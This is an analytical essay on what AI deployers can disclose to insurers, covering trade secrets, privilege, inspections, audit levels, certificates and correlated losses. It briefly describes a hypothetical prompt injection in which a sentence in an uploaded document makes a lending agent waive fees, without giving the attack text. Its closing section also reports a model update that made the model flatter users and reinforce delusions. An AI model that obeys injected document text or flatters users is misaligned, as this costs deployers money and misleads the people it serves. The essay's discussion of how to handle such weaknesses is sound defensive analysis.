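The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects almost any business or technical information that its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. EU Directive 2016/943 similarly requires that the information be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. The consumer lender's instructions to its AI agent might qualify if staff spent months refining them, but its use of an agent would not, since any borrower can see it.

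Under both laws, an owner can share a trade secret with some people and keep it protected. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data Monsanto had given to a government agency, the US Supreme Court explained that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. A confidentiality agreement creates that duty, so an owner can disclose a secret under one without losing protection. The agreement should limit use of the information to insurance, bind the broker and any reinsurer, and last as long as the secret does, because some US courts have treated the expiry of such an agreement as the end of protection.

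A company can still object that a confidentiality agreement will not stop a leak. A broker may send one application to ten insurers. Nine of them will not sell the policy, and some insure the applicant's competitors. If a competitor's AI agent later behaves suspiciously like the applicant's, the applicant will struggle to prove where the competitor got the idea. Even if the applicant wins damages, the competitor will still know the secret.

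The broker can reduce this risk by sending all ten insurers a summary and giving the details only to the one the lender chooses. More importantly, insurers rarely need the most valuable secrets to set a price. The calculation of the lender's $60,000 expected loss used only figures on usage, errors and claims, not the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), training data or source code. A deployer that rents its model does not have the weights anyway. If a company trained its own model and wants cover for copyright claims, the insurer needs to know where the training data came from, but a list of sources and licences is enough.

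The insurer needs failure rates, test conditions and the status of safeguards, even if they are commercially sensitive. The UK Insurance Act 2015 makes no exception for trade secrets, so an applicant that silently leaves out a material test result because it is confidential breaches its duty. It can instead tell the insurer that a confidential result exists and let the insurer decide whether to ask for it.

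American courts have disagreed about whether a description of a system can replace access to its code. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) discusses two cases involving TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California court refused a defendant's request for the source code, partly because patents and articles already described the method. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court granted such a request. It had heard about FST, a similar program, whose code contained a choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt and that nobody could have found in the documentation.

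Insurers should therefore distrust a description that comes without test results, but they seldom need the code. The defendant needs it to find out why the program produced one particular result. The lender's insurer wants to know how many of the 400,000 conversations go wrong, which it can learn from a large, realistic test. Cen and colleagues similarly argue that one form of access can often replace another. Someone who cannot see inside a model may learn as much by querying it, given enough computing power and access to user logs.

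### Prompts, thresholds and unreleased tests

Some information, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer gives its model), is both valuable to a competitor and useful to an underwriter. The prompt may reveal business rules that took months to develop and limits that an attacker could try to get around. The underwriter needs to know what the limits are and whether software enforces them, so a list with those details will usually suffice in place of the prompt itself.

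The insurer also needs to know that the lender tested the same prompt it now uses. The lender can show this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Changing a single letter changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to a long prompt. The lender gives the insurer the code when the policy starts. After a large claim, the lender can show the prompt to an investigator, who can recalculate the code to check that the text is the same. A matching code doesn't prove that the lender ran that prompt every day, so the investigator also needs the logs.

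Suppose the lender's filter scores each request for debt advice from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above a threshold of 0.80. Someone who knew the threshold could more easily write forbidden requests that score just below it. Disclosing a hash of the threshold (a code calculated from it) would not keep it secret, because an attacker could hash every likely number until one matched. The insurer can do without the threshold if it knows how well the filter works. If the lender raised the threshold to 0.90 and the share of forbidden requests blocked fell from 97% to 91%, three times as many would get through. The lender should report that fall but can keep both thresholds secret.

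Tests of unreleased products may reveal a company's plans. If the lender is testing an agent that approves new loans, the insurer needs to know only if the agent will launch during the policy year. In that case, the lender should tell the insurer the agent's purpose, expected launch date and test results before launch. The insurer does not need the test questions, which lose their value if they leak and someone tunes a system to answer them. Test results that belong to a model developer are harder to share because the lender may have promised to keep them confidential. The lender then needs the developer's permission, preferably in the original contract.

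### A file of known weaknesses

A disclosure duty would put descriptions of many companies' weaknesses in one place. An insurer with 900 customers on one model version might hold a working attack on that version, a list of the 900 companies and each company's policy limit. A thief who stole these records would know whom to attack, how to do it and how much ransom to demand.

Criminals already attack the companies that would hold these files. The broker Arthur J. Gallagher suffered a ransomware attack in 2020. In March 2021, attackers locked the systems of CNA, a large US insurer that sells cyber cover, and Bloomberg reported that CNA paid them $40 million. That same month, a member of the REvil ransomware group told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that insurers were attractive targets because their files show which companies have cover.

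The answer is to keep the recipe for an attack out of the file. Suppose that in June, after the lender has let its agent waive late fees of up to $50, a tester finds a sentence that makes the agent waive the fee every time a borrower includes it in an uploaded document. If the sentence leaked and 2,000 borrowers used it, the lender would lose $100,000. It could tell its insurer:

"On 10 June, testers found that an uploaded document can trigger an unjustified fee waiver of up to $50. Any waiver after an upload now needs staff approval. We expect to fix the fault by 24 June."

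This notice lets an underwriter estimate the possible loss without giving a thief enough information to carry out the attack. Until the fault is fixed, the lender can withhold the exact sentence, the steps to reproduce the attack and the name of the faulty component. It should never send passwords or other credentials. It should still disclose that the weakness exists, along with the worst plausible loss, the date of discovery, the temporary safeguard and the repair deadline.

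Some weaknesses in AI systems may never be fully fixed. Joerg Proeve, the former insurance executive, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership that they are harder to define than ordinary network flaws and that "there's no patch to deploy". A rule that lets a company withhold details "until fixed" could therefore let it withhold them forever. A reasonable limit would be 90 days, the period security researchers often give a software company before they publish a flaw. After that, the insurer should price the weakness as permanent and, if the possible loss is large, send a specialist to see the attack demonstrated.

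### What claimants could obtain

If a borrower sues the lender over a wrong payment date, the lender's test report will help the borrower, because it implies about 800 harmful errors a year and proves that managers knew about them. The borrower's lawyer could argue that the lender was careless to keep the agent running, and could start looking for other borrowers harmed by the errors.

Such a report is especially valuable because claimants have trouble getting evidence about AI systems. Cen and colleagues found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. They describe a "Catch-22" in which a party needs the evidence to justify its request for it. An insurer's file could provide that justification. Cen and colleagues also found that when courts did order disclosure, cases often settled if the system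 had clear flaws. Because the 24 proceedings concern one program, and its source code is much more sensitive than a test report, they do not predict how often courts would order a lender to produce a test report.

A claimant may be able to get the information a deployer gives its insurer. In US federal lawsuits, a defendant must hand over any insurance policy that might pay the claim, without waiting for a request. This rule does not cover the insurance application, but the claimant can request it if it is relevant. If the insurer has attached the application to the policy, the claimant will probably get both.

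This objection is weaker than it looks, because the claimant can usually demand the test report from the lender. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The lender ran the test to find out whether its agent worked, so the report was probably never privileged, in which case sending the insurer a copy gives up no protection. Disclosure might lead a claimant to a report they would otherwise have missed, but a competent lawyer will ask for test results anyway.

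### Privilege and the common-interest doctrine

The danger is greater for privileged documents, such as a lawyer's opinion on whether borrowers would win in court. In the United States, a company that voluntarily shows such a document to an outsider usually waives the privilege, and a claimant can then demand the document. The common-interest doctrine is an exception that lets parties with a shared legal interest exchange privileged material without waiving the privilege.

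An insurance application will often fall outside the exception. In *Ambac v Countrywide* (2016), New York's highest court held that the exception covers only communications about pending or reasonably anticipated litigation. It therefore did not cover legal advice that Bank of America and the mortgage lender Countrywide had shared while preparing to merge. A company buying insurance usually has no particular lawsuit in view, and its interest in a good price is commercial. In *Linde Thomson v RTC* (1993), a federal appeals court also refused to treat everything a policyholder tells its liability insurer as privileged, distinguishing requests for legal help with a specific claim from ordinary communications. Some US states, however, apply the exception even when no litigation is expected.

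The common-interest doctrine can help an insurer against its own customer. In *Waste Management v International Surplus Lines* (1991), companies that had settled pollution lawsuits sought reimbursement from their insurers, who disputed cover and demanded the companies' defence lawyers' files. The Supreme Court of Illinois ordered the companies to produce them, partly because both sides had shared an interest in defeating the original claims. Many other courts have rejected this reasoning, but a company cannot assume that its own court will.

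Under English law, by contrast, a company can generally show a privileged document to one outsider in confidence and for a limited purpose without losing the privilege against everyone else, as the Court of Appeal accepted in *Gotha City v Sotheby's* (1998).

In either country, the lender can avoid most of the problem by keeping facts and legal advice in separate documents. It can then give the insurer the error rate, the number of complaints and the amounts paid, while keeping the lawyer's opinion to itself. If a borrower later sues and the insurer takes part in the defence, the lender and insurer have a real common legal interest, which they can record in a written agreement before sharing the lawyer's advice. Separate documents also help prevent lawyers from keeping the cause of an incident out of writing, as they often do after cyberattacks.

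Policyholders also worry that the insurer will use the records to refuse a claim. In an interview with the policyholder lawyer David Halbreich, Help Net Security notes that underwriters now ask for bias tests and evaluation results, and that the answers can become part of the policy. Halbreich advises companies to negotiate wording under which a misstatement counts against them only if it was material and someone knew it was false. Like the similar proposal for cyber policies, such wording would give applicants less reason to check their answers.

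### Why having no records is also risky

A company that avoids testing so that claimants will find no test results may still be negligent. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A borrower could similarly argue that a lender should have run a test costing a few thousand dollars before it deployed an agent in 400,000 conversations.

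Records can also defeat a weak claim, such as when a conversation log shows that the agent gave the right date to a borrower who says otherwise. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records could significantly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. That is expert opinion about another industry, and it does not show that the benefit outweighs the harm for every company. A lender that records a serious fault and ignores it will be worse off in court than one that never looked, but the record also gives the lender a strong reason to repair the fault.

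### Showing less and proving enough

The easiest way to protect sensitive material is to send the insurer only summary scores. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters reward customers who share these scores and give meaningfully lower premiums to those who allow evaluators deeper access. The insurer still has to take the company's word for a score, even when the company reports the test conditions with it.

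A supervised reading room lets the underwriter check that word. Companies use a similar arrangement, called a clean room, when one is considering buying another. The buyer's reviewers examine confidential documents in an isolated digital or physical space and take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. An insurer could likewise keep the engineer who reads the lender's prompt from working on rival lenders' accounts.

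The insurer leaves a reading room without copies, which could lead to a dispute after a claim. The lender may say that it showed the underwriter a failed test that the underwriter doesn't remember. Both should therefore sign a dated list of the documents, with a hash of each one. The lender keeps the documents, and either side can later use the list to prove what the underwriter had the chance to read.

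### How nuclear insurers inspect

On-site inspection also lets the insurer see whether people do what the documents describe. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has long inspected the plants it covers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Nuclear Insurance*, ANI is the only pool of insurers that writes nuclear liability cover in the United States. Its policies pay up to $500 million per site for harm to people and property outside the plant.

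In *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW, ANI engineering director Seth Breitmaier says the inspections are meant to make a claim less likely and to make sure that ANI can defend one. Inspectors look at the programmes most closely tied to the policy, including groundwater monitoring, fire protection, radioactive waste and emergency response. For a separate policy that covers contract workers, they concentrate on radiation protection, including how the plant measures each worker's exposure. The licence holder has to deal with any gap they find.

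According to *Engineering for Safety*, published by American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), ANI's inspections supplement those of the regulator and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body, and ANI stays in contact with both to avoid duplication. ANI also shares its reports and recommendations with the plants (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*).

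ANI converts the findings into an engineering rating factor that can add a surcharge to the premium. In his later paper, Trout reports that this factor correlates with the regulator's reports and with a safety index from INPO that is usually private. The correlation suggests that the inspectors measure real differences in safety, although all three organisations could miss the same problems.

An insurer could inspect the lender in a day. The insurer's engineer could watch staff stop the agent, compare the permission settings with the lender's answers, and read 50 randomly chosen conversations on the lender's own screens. The engineer would leave with a list of findings and no customer data. Unlike a nuclear plant, an AI agent can change the following week, so the findings should name the version inspected and lapse when the agent changes materially. AI insurers also lack ANI's power to insist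 on inspections, because the lender could switch to an insurer that doesn't inspect, while a US nuclear operator must have liability cover and has only one pool to buy it from.

### Assessors who report only their findings

An independent assessor can examine material that a company would never show an insurer, and report only the conclusions. Proeve compares this role to that of a credit rating agency, which stands between a borrower and a lender. But a rating agency paid by the company it rates has a reason to be generous, and an assessor could have the same conflict of interest.

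*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed plan for such assessments. It concerns developers of the most capable models and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Some co-authors work for companies that sell assessments.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
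|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Also some of the system's inner workings, samples of logs, past incidents, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
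| AAL-3 | Several years | Any model, process or decision, including the weights | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also the computer hardware, with surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the two higher levels not yet feasible. An AAL-1 audit would cost far more than the lender's whole premium, but many policyholders could share one audit of a popular model. A $450,000 audit shared among 3,000 policies would cost $150 per policy.

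The levels also show what a company gives up by withholding information. A developer that allows only ordinary access for three weeks can get a report that the auditors found no serious problem in that time, but not one that says no such problem exists. Similarly, the lender can fairly refuse to show its prompt, but it should not then expect the same discount as a company that showed everything. Brundage and colleagues go further and say that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. An insurer should do so only if the company also refuses a less revealing substitute.

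Auditors can protect what they see in several ways. They can work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and the company can give each auditor only part of the information. In a newer method, the test runs inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip, so that the auditor never sees the model's weights and the developer never sees the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft software, though by January 2026 only on small systems not in live use.

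An assessor does less to solve the litigation problem, because a court can order it to produce its report and working papers as evidence too. Only a change in the law would reliably protect those documents.

### Protecting shared records by law

Some laws already protect sensitive records that companies give to the government. Colorado's SB21-169, which regulates insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data, treats the information they give the state insurance commissioner as proprietary. The commissioner can use this information but cannot make it public. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) notes the drawback that individuals and campaign groups then have to rely on the regulator to spot problems.

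The nuclear industry won similar protection in court. An industry body had compiled safety reports from plant employees' candid comments and given them to the regulator, and a campaign group requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the court held that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had provided voluntarily and would not normally publish.

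A compulsory disclosure duty would have fitted awkwardly with that ruling, because the Department of Justice told agencies in *Exemption 4 Under Critical Mass* (1993) to apply an older test to information that companies had to submit. The difference has mattered less since *Food Marketing Institute v Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers commercial information that its owner keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. But these rules limit only what the government releases to the public. They do not stop a claimant from demanding the same records from the company or apply to records that a company gives a private insurer.

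Trout and colleagues want governments to change the rules on court evidence so that companies have less reason to hide or destroy incident data. One model is the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which protects analyses of medical errors that hospitals prepare for specialised safety organisations, but not the original medical records. A similar law for AI could stop claimants from using a deployer's reports to its insurer, but still let them demand the deployer's own logs and test results. If the law also protected the originals, a company could hide damaging evidence by sending it to its insurer.

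Until such a law exists, deployers will have to rely on sharing less. The table gives the least revealing form of each type of information that an underwriter could still use.

| Information | Least revealing form that still works |
|---|---|
| Weights, training data and source code | None of these. The model's name and version are enough, plus a list of data sources if the deployer trained the model and wants copyright cover |
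| System prompt | A list of limits, stating which ones software enforces, and a hash of the tested text |
| Filter thresholds | The shares of forbidden requests blocked and harmless requests wrongly blocked, with notice if the filter gets weaker |
| Failure rates and test conditions | A summary report with the number of runs and errors. The underwriter can read sample transcripts in a reading room |
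| Tests of unreleased products | Nothing if the launch falls outside the policy year. Otherwise, the purpose, launch date and summary results |
| Status of safeguards | Dated settings with credentials removed, or an inspector's confirmation |
| Unfixed weaknesses | The type of harm, worst plausible loss, temporary safeguard and repair deadline, without the method of attack |
| Conversation logs | Monthly totals. An inspector can read a random sample on the deployer's premises |
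| Near misses | Totals, causes and unrepaired faults |
| Incidents that harmed someone | A factual account, separate from legal advice, with customers' names removed until the insurer needs them for a claim |
| Lawyers' opinions | Nothing at the application stage |
| A developer's confidential tests | An independent assessor's findings on the named model version |

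## Whether insurers can judge what they are told

An insurer that receives a full disclosure has to understand it, check it and turn it into a price or a policy condition, without driving the customer to a competitor. Suppose the hypothetical lender reports that its AI agent made six harmful errors in 3,000 test conversations. An underwriter who doesn't know what a realistic test looks like can't judge whether this result is worth anything. Even an underwriter who does know may be unable to use it if the insurer's pricing formula includes only revenue and industry.

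### What underwriters believe about their clients

In its mid-2025 survey, the Lloyd's Market Association asked members whether clients' procedures were good enough to deal with particular AI losses, such as wrong advice from a professional firm. Underwriters gave 94% of the responses. In 45% of responses, members judged the procedures adequate to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in most cases. In another 37%, they judged them adequate to keep the loss from becoming severe, and in 18%, inadequate. The two favourable answers together made up 82% of responses, so the usual summary, that nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, understates their confidence.

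Respondents had little basis for their confidence in clients' risk management. The association describes insurers as "remote" from their clients' use of AI and says that most answers rested on opinion because data was scarce. In the professional advice scenario, 33% of respondents did not know whether clients tested their AI under realistic conditions, yet 89% rated the clients' risk management as adequate. The sample was also small, with no more than 19 responses to any scenario, so 89% is about 17 people.

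Trout and colleagues see "a significant disconnect" between the Lloyd's survey result and one from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior managers in 24 countries in August and September 2025, and only 21% said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

The surveys are only loosely comparable. The Lloyd's definition of AI covers almost any software that makes statistical predictions, including the software in self-driving cars, while Deloitte's 21% concerns agents alone. "Adequate" is also a lower standard than "mature", and a company with hardly any agents may not need mature governance of them. Only 23% of the companies in Deloitte's survey used agents at least moderately, and the published figures do not show how many of these were among the 21% with mature governance. Nearly all of them could have been, or none. Underwriters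 may also have chosen better-run clients, although Trout and colleagues doubt this explains the whole gap.

The comparison therefore does not prove that the underwriters were wrong about their clients. The Lloyd's answers alone are more worrying than the comparison, because they show that underwriters judged clients favourably without the relevant facts. Some clients may not have those facts either. One AI leader whom Deloitte interviewed had discovered that their company kept no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running.

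### From reading a disclosure to using it

Some facts about an AI system take little expertise to understand. An underwriter can use the number of payments an agent makes without approval much as a motor insurer uses the number of vans in a fleet. It is harder to judge whether a red team did its job well, or whether a filter that blocked 97% of forbidden requests in a test will block as many in real use. Schwarcz and Wolff think most insurers are unlikely to employ people who can audit AI systems at this level. Munich Re and Armilla already examine the systems they cover, so this doubt applies mainly to ordinary insurers, whose existing policies carry most of the risk.

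An insurer without specialists can hire an outside firm to check a disclosure, but it then has to judge the firm. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 companies offering AI assurance in the United Kingdom alone. Few if any are accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the national body that evaluates assessors.

The evidence is mixed on whether insurers use what they learn to set prices. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, while Schwarcz and Wolff report that revenue and industry determine most cyber premiums. Both can be true if insurers apply modest discounts to a price based mainly on revenue and industry. A 25% discount would be too small for AI deployers that differ as much as the two kinds of lender in the earlier example, whose expected losses are $60,000 and $180,000 a year. If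 the riskier lender pays $180,000 and the careful one gets 25% off, the careful one still pays $135,000, more than twice its expected loss.

Whether customers will put up with detailed questions depends on why they are buying insurance. A young company that sells AI agents to cautious businesses can use its insurance as a sign of quality, so Trout and colleagues expect such early buyers to accept heavy audits. They also cite a Geneva Association survey in which more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for cover tailored to generative AI. But business leaders who would pay more may still not accept close examination. The furniture retailer renewing its general liability policy has no use for such a sign and would probably prefer the shorter form.

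### Why sceptics doubt that insurers will make AI safer

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to model some AI risks. Crashes of self-driving cars, for example, are visible and may become frequent enough to predict reliably. They are more doubtful about generative and agentic systems, whose failures might include an agent ordering unwanted supplies or a chatbot not alerting anyone about a suicidal user. Outsiders rarely see these failures. Sometimes even the victim cannot tell that AI played a part, such as when a criminal uses it to find a software flaw and write the malware that exploits it.

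Their most serious objection to a disclosure duty is the lack of agreement about which AI safeguards work. An insurer could receive a complete and truthful list of a deployer's safeguards and still not know which ones deserve a discount.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this weakness affects how policyholders behave. An insurer that cannot measure risk sets prices by the policyholder's size and industry. A company that spends money on safety then pays the same premium as one that doesn't, and much of the benefit goes to the insurer. Insurers can still cut costs by bringing in lawyers early or demanding symbolic safeguards that look good in court. Policyholders might then face less liability without their systems becoming any safer.

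Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that, in every kind of insurance, many of the precautions insurers demand only cancel the carelessness that insurance encourages. If a deployer is tempted to dismiss its human reviewers only because it is insured, requiring it to keep them makes the public no safer than it would have been without the policy. To act as a regulator, the insurer would have to make the deployer more careful than it was before buying cover. Abraham and Schwarcz think this happens much less often than enthusiasts suggest.

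Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue take the opposite view in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They point out that government regulators usually have no better information than anyone else and do not earn more for using it well, while an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money.

A disclosure duty can be useful even if no company changes its behaviour, because it reduces adverse selection if it lets careful deployers buy cover at a fair price. But a government that adopts the duty to improve safety needs evidence that insurers reduce harm as well as price it.

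### Trout's reply

Trout (2026) answers Schwarcz and Wolff directly in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout says that the underlying research predates Trout's job at AIUC and that AIUC did not fund it.

Trout's earlier paper on regulation by insurance accepts Abraham and Schwarcz's test and argues that insurers can pass it where companies would have too little reason to be careful without insurance. In fire insurance, for example, a fire-resistant roof might cost $5,000 and prevent $3,000 of expected damage to the owner's house and $4,000 to the neighbours' houses. The owner would not buy it. An insurer that covers the whole street would save $7,000, so it could pay for the roof and still save $2,000.

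By this reasoning, insurers can contribute most where an accident would be catastrophic and would harm people who are not the company's customers. Trout sees much less potential for them to help with small losses or with accidents that harm a product's own buyers, because companies already lose business when they treat customers badly. The lender's wrong payment dates are an example of these less promising cases. Trout's hopes for insurance as a regulator are based on the few developers of the most capable models, and they apply only partly to ordinary deployers.

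The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Trout accepts that insurance can encourage recklessness, that AI changes too quickly for traditional statistical models, and that insurers sometimes find lawyers a better investment than safety. Both sides praise California's SB 53 and think insurers will not produce enough information without public rules. According to Trout, even sceptics accept that a dedicated insurer with real power over its members can improve safety, as in nuclear power. The two sides disagree on the following points of fact.

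| Question | Schwarcz and Wolff | Trout |
|---|---|---|
| Can insurers manage without years of claims? | Incidents are too few and too varied to build reliable models | Insurers can test live systems cheaply and already know what many lawsuits cost |
| Have cyber insurers reduced harm? | Largely not, after more than two decades | They have recently begun to, with continuous scans and required safeguards |
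| Is a crude price better than none? | It gives companies no reason to invest in safeguards | It still makes companies pay more as they use more AI |
| Can insurers handle catastrophes? | The possible losses exceed what they can cover and make them wary | Nuclear insurers estimated the risk well with very little data |

Trout is right that an AI system is easier to test than a nuclear reactor, but without past claims, insurers still have to guess how many errors lead to claims. An insurer could check these guesses by recording its predicted claims for each policyholder before the year begins and publishing how they compared with the results.

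Trout and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence from cyber insurance. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurers, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios paid out 29% of premiums on average over several years, far less than the rest of the market. They credit better selection of customers and better loss prevention. However, they ranked the insurers by the results they want to explain, and some insurers would come out ahead by luck in any year. The pattern would be more convincing if the same companies led every time. They also cite a German survey in which losses at insured businesses grew by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made those businesses safer, or they may have turned away the businesses most likely to suffer an attack. Either explanation would show some ability to judge applicants, which a disclosure duty needs, but only the first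 would show that insurance reduced harm.

Both sides are partly right about crude prices. Suppose an insurer charges each of the two lenders $120,000 because each has 400,000 conversations a year. A lender that doubled its use of the agent would pay $240,000, so the price gives it some reason to limit that use. But a lender that cut its error rate by two-thirds would save nothing. An insurer that prices this way also has no use for any disclosure beyond the number of conversations.

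The nuclear example concerns the risk of a whole industry. In the 1970s, insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years (400 reactors running for one year, for example). According to Trout, this proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. This suggests that insurers can price a rare danger when they cover it knowingly. It does not show that they could tell a safe plant from a dangerous one, which is the harder task when thousands of deployers apply for cover.

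For now, the evidence on ordinary insurers favours the sceptics, because few have shown that they can tell a careful deployer from a careless one. Trout argues more convincingly that they could learn, since an AI failure can be rehearsed 3,000 times before an insurer sets the premium, which was not possible with reactor accidents.

### Certificates and outside assessors

An insurer that lacks expertise can rely on an outside assessor, though one paid by the applicant has a reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this criticism of plans for independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government would license to certify AI companies. It proposes compulsory insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk also has money at stake. An insurer could get part of this benefit by choosing the assessor itself, but not if it was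 so desperate for new customers that it wanted every applicant to pass.

A certification standard saves the insurer from ordering a separate assessment for each applicant. AIUC-1, which AIUC released in 2025 and revises every quarter, covers the security, safety and reliability of AI systems that businesses deploy, especially agents. To earn and keep the certificate, a company must reach set scores in standardised quarterly tests. To limit hallucinations, for example, the standard requires technical safeguards such as citations that users can see and filters that check an answer against its sources. An outside tester must also confirm that the system performs well enough.

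Other standards require less proof on this point, according to Trout and colleagues. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention hallucinations and sets no test scores. NIST's voluntary framework covers hallucinations and recommends safeguards, but nobody certifies companies against it. Both need fewer revisions than AIUC-1 and suit more kinds of AI. The paper discloses that Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC. It also lists AIUC-1's disadvantages, including the burden on companies and the difficulty of keeping up with constant revisions.

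AIUC owns the standard, which gives it conflicting incentives. It has a reason to make the tests demanding if it loses money when a certified system fails, but a reason to make them easy if it earns mainly from attracting new customers. An insurer that relies on the certificate should ask how much of each loss AIUC bears.

A certificate also hides differences among the companies that pass. Suppose a standard allows harmful errors in up to 1% of conversations, and one lender passes with 1% and another with 0.1%. Under the earlier assumptions about claims, at 400,000 conversations a year, the first lender's expected annual loss is $300,000 and the second's is $30,000. An insurer that sees only the certificates would charge both lenders the same, so it should ask for the scores and the test conditions.

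### A fire scale for AI

Property insurers in the United States have long used shared scores to judge risks they could not easily measure alone. The Insurance Services Office, which also wrote the generative AI exclusions, uses its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule to score communities from 0 to 105.5 on how well they can fight fires. The score depends on emergency communications, the fire department's equipment and training, and the water supply. A better score brings lower premiums. A companion schedule uses more than 1,200 data points to score how well a community adopts and enforces building codes.

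Trout and colleagues propose a similar score for AI agents that would combine up-to-date safeguards, monitoring, stress tests and governance. A small insurer could use such a score without understanding every test behind it. A company could also see what to improve to lower its premium.

Their evidence that the fire schedules work is weaker than they suggest. They cite a finding that adopting updated building codes yields $11 in benefits for every $1 spent. That supports stricter codes, but it does not show that the insurers' scores predict fires or that discounts persuaded any town to buy a better fire engine.

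The analogy is also imperfect because the fire schedule rates a service that protects a whole community. The closest AI equivalent might be a score for a model developer's filters, monitoring and incident response, which serve thousands of deployers. A score for one deployer's agent would be more like an inspection of a single building. Fire departments and water mains also change slowly, while a new model version could make an AI score out of date within weeks.

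Anyone designing the AI score would have to decide how much each part counts. Suppose governance and test results are each worth 50 points. A company with excellent paperwork and an unreliable agent might score 45 and 20, while one with poor paperwork and a reliable agent might score 20 and 45, so both would total 65. If reliability affects claims more than governance does, the equal totals would mislead the insurer, but nobody yet has the claims data to check whether it does.

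No published evidence shows that AIUC-1, any rival certificate or any composite score predicts AI losses. Trout and colleagues treat the question as open and say that the market's early, audit-heavy years should show which safeguards reduce losses and which tests best predict them.

Testing whether certified deployers make fewer claims will take many policyholders. Suppose 2% of uncertified deployers make a claim each year, compared with 1% of certified ones. An insurer would need about 2,300 deployers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year's claims. During that year, AIUC would have revised its standard four times, and many of the deployers would have changed models. If the certified group did make fewer claims, the reason might be that careful companies are more likely to seek certificates. An insurer could still use the certificate to set prices, but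 a regulator could not conclude that requiring it would make other companies safer.

### Losses that strike everyone at once

An insurer that knew everything about each deployer would still face accumulation risk, the risk that many of them have losses at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 2% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $20 million a year. If the losses are independent, $33 million would cover them in more than 99 years out of 100. But if all the losses come from one fault in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once in 50 years. In both cases, the expected loss is $20 million a year and each deployer's risk is 2%.

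If investors want an 8% return on the money the insurer must keep available, that return adds about $2,600 to each policy's expected cost of $20,000 when losses are independent, and $80,000 when they come from a shared fault. A deployer could disclose everything about its agent and still be charged $100,000 because other companies use the same model.

An insurer that knows which models its customers run can limit how many customers it accepts on one model, or give better terms to a deployer that has tested a backup from another developer. But it cannot spread the risk very far when three developers supply most of the market. Two deployers with different models may still fail together if both rely on the same cloud company. Trout and colleagues report that three such companies provide about 60% of the computing services on which AI agents run.

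Some shared causes of loss will not appear in any deployer's disclosure. A single appeal court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for conduct that their lawyers had considered safe. A developer may also change a model between policy renewals. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Faults can also arise when agents from many companies interact. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

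### Catastrophes beyond private capital

Insurers could not pay for the largest losses even if they knew exactly how likely those losses were. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

Insurers discovered such an exposure too late with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They lost $32.5 billion, according to Trout, and then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Construction projects and airlines stopped because their lenders required the insurance, and the US government had to intervene. Better disclosure could warn insurers earlier about a similar AI risk, but they might respond by excluding it earlier, which would protect them and leave victims no better off.

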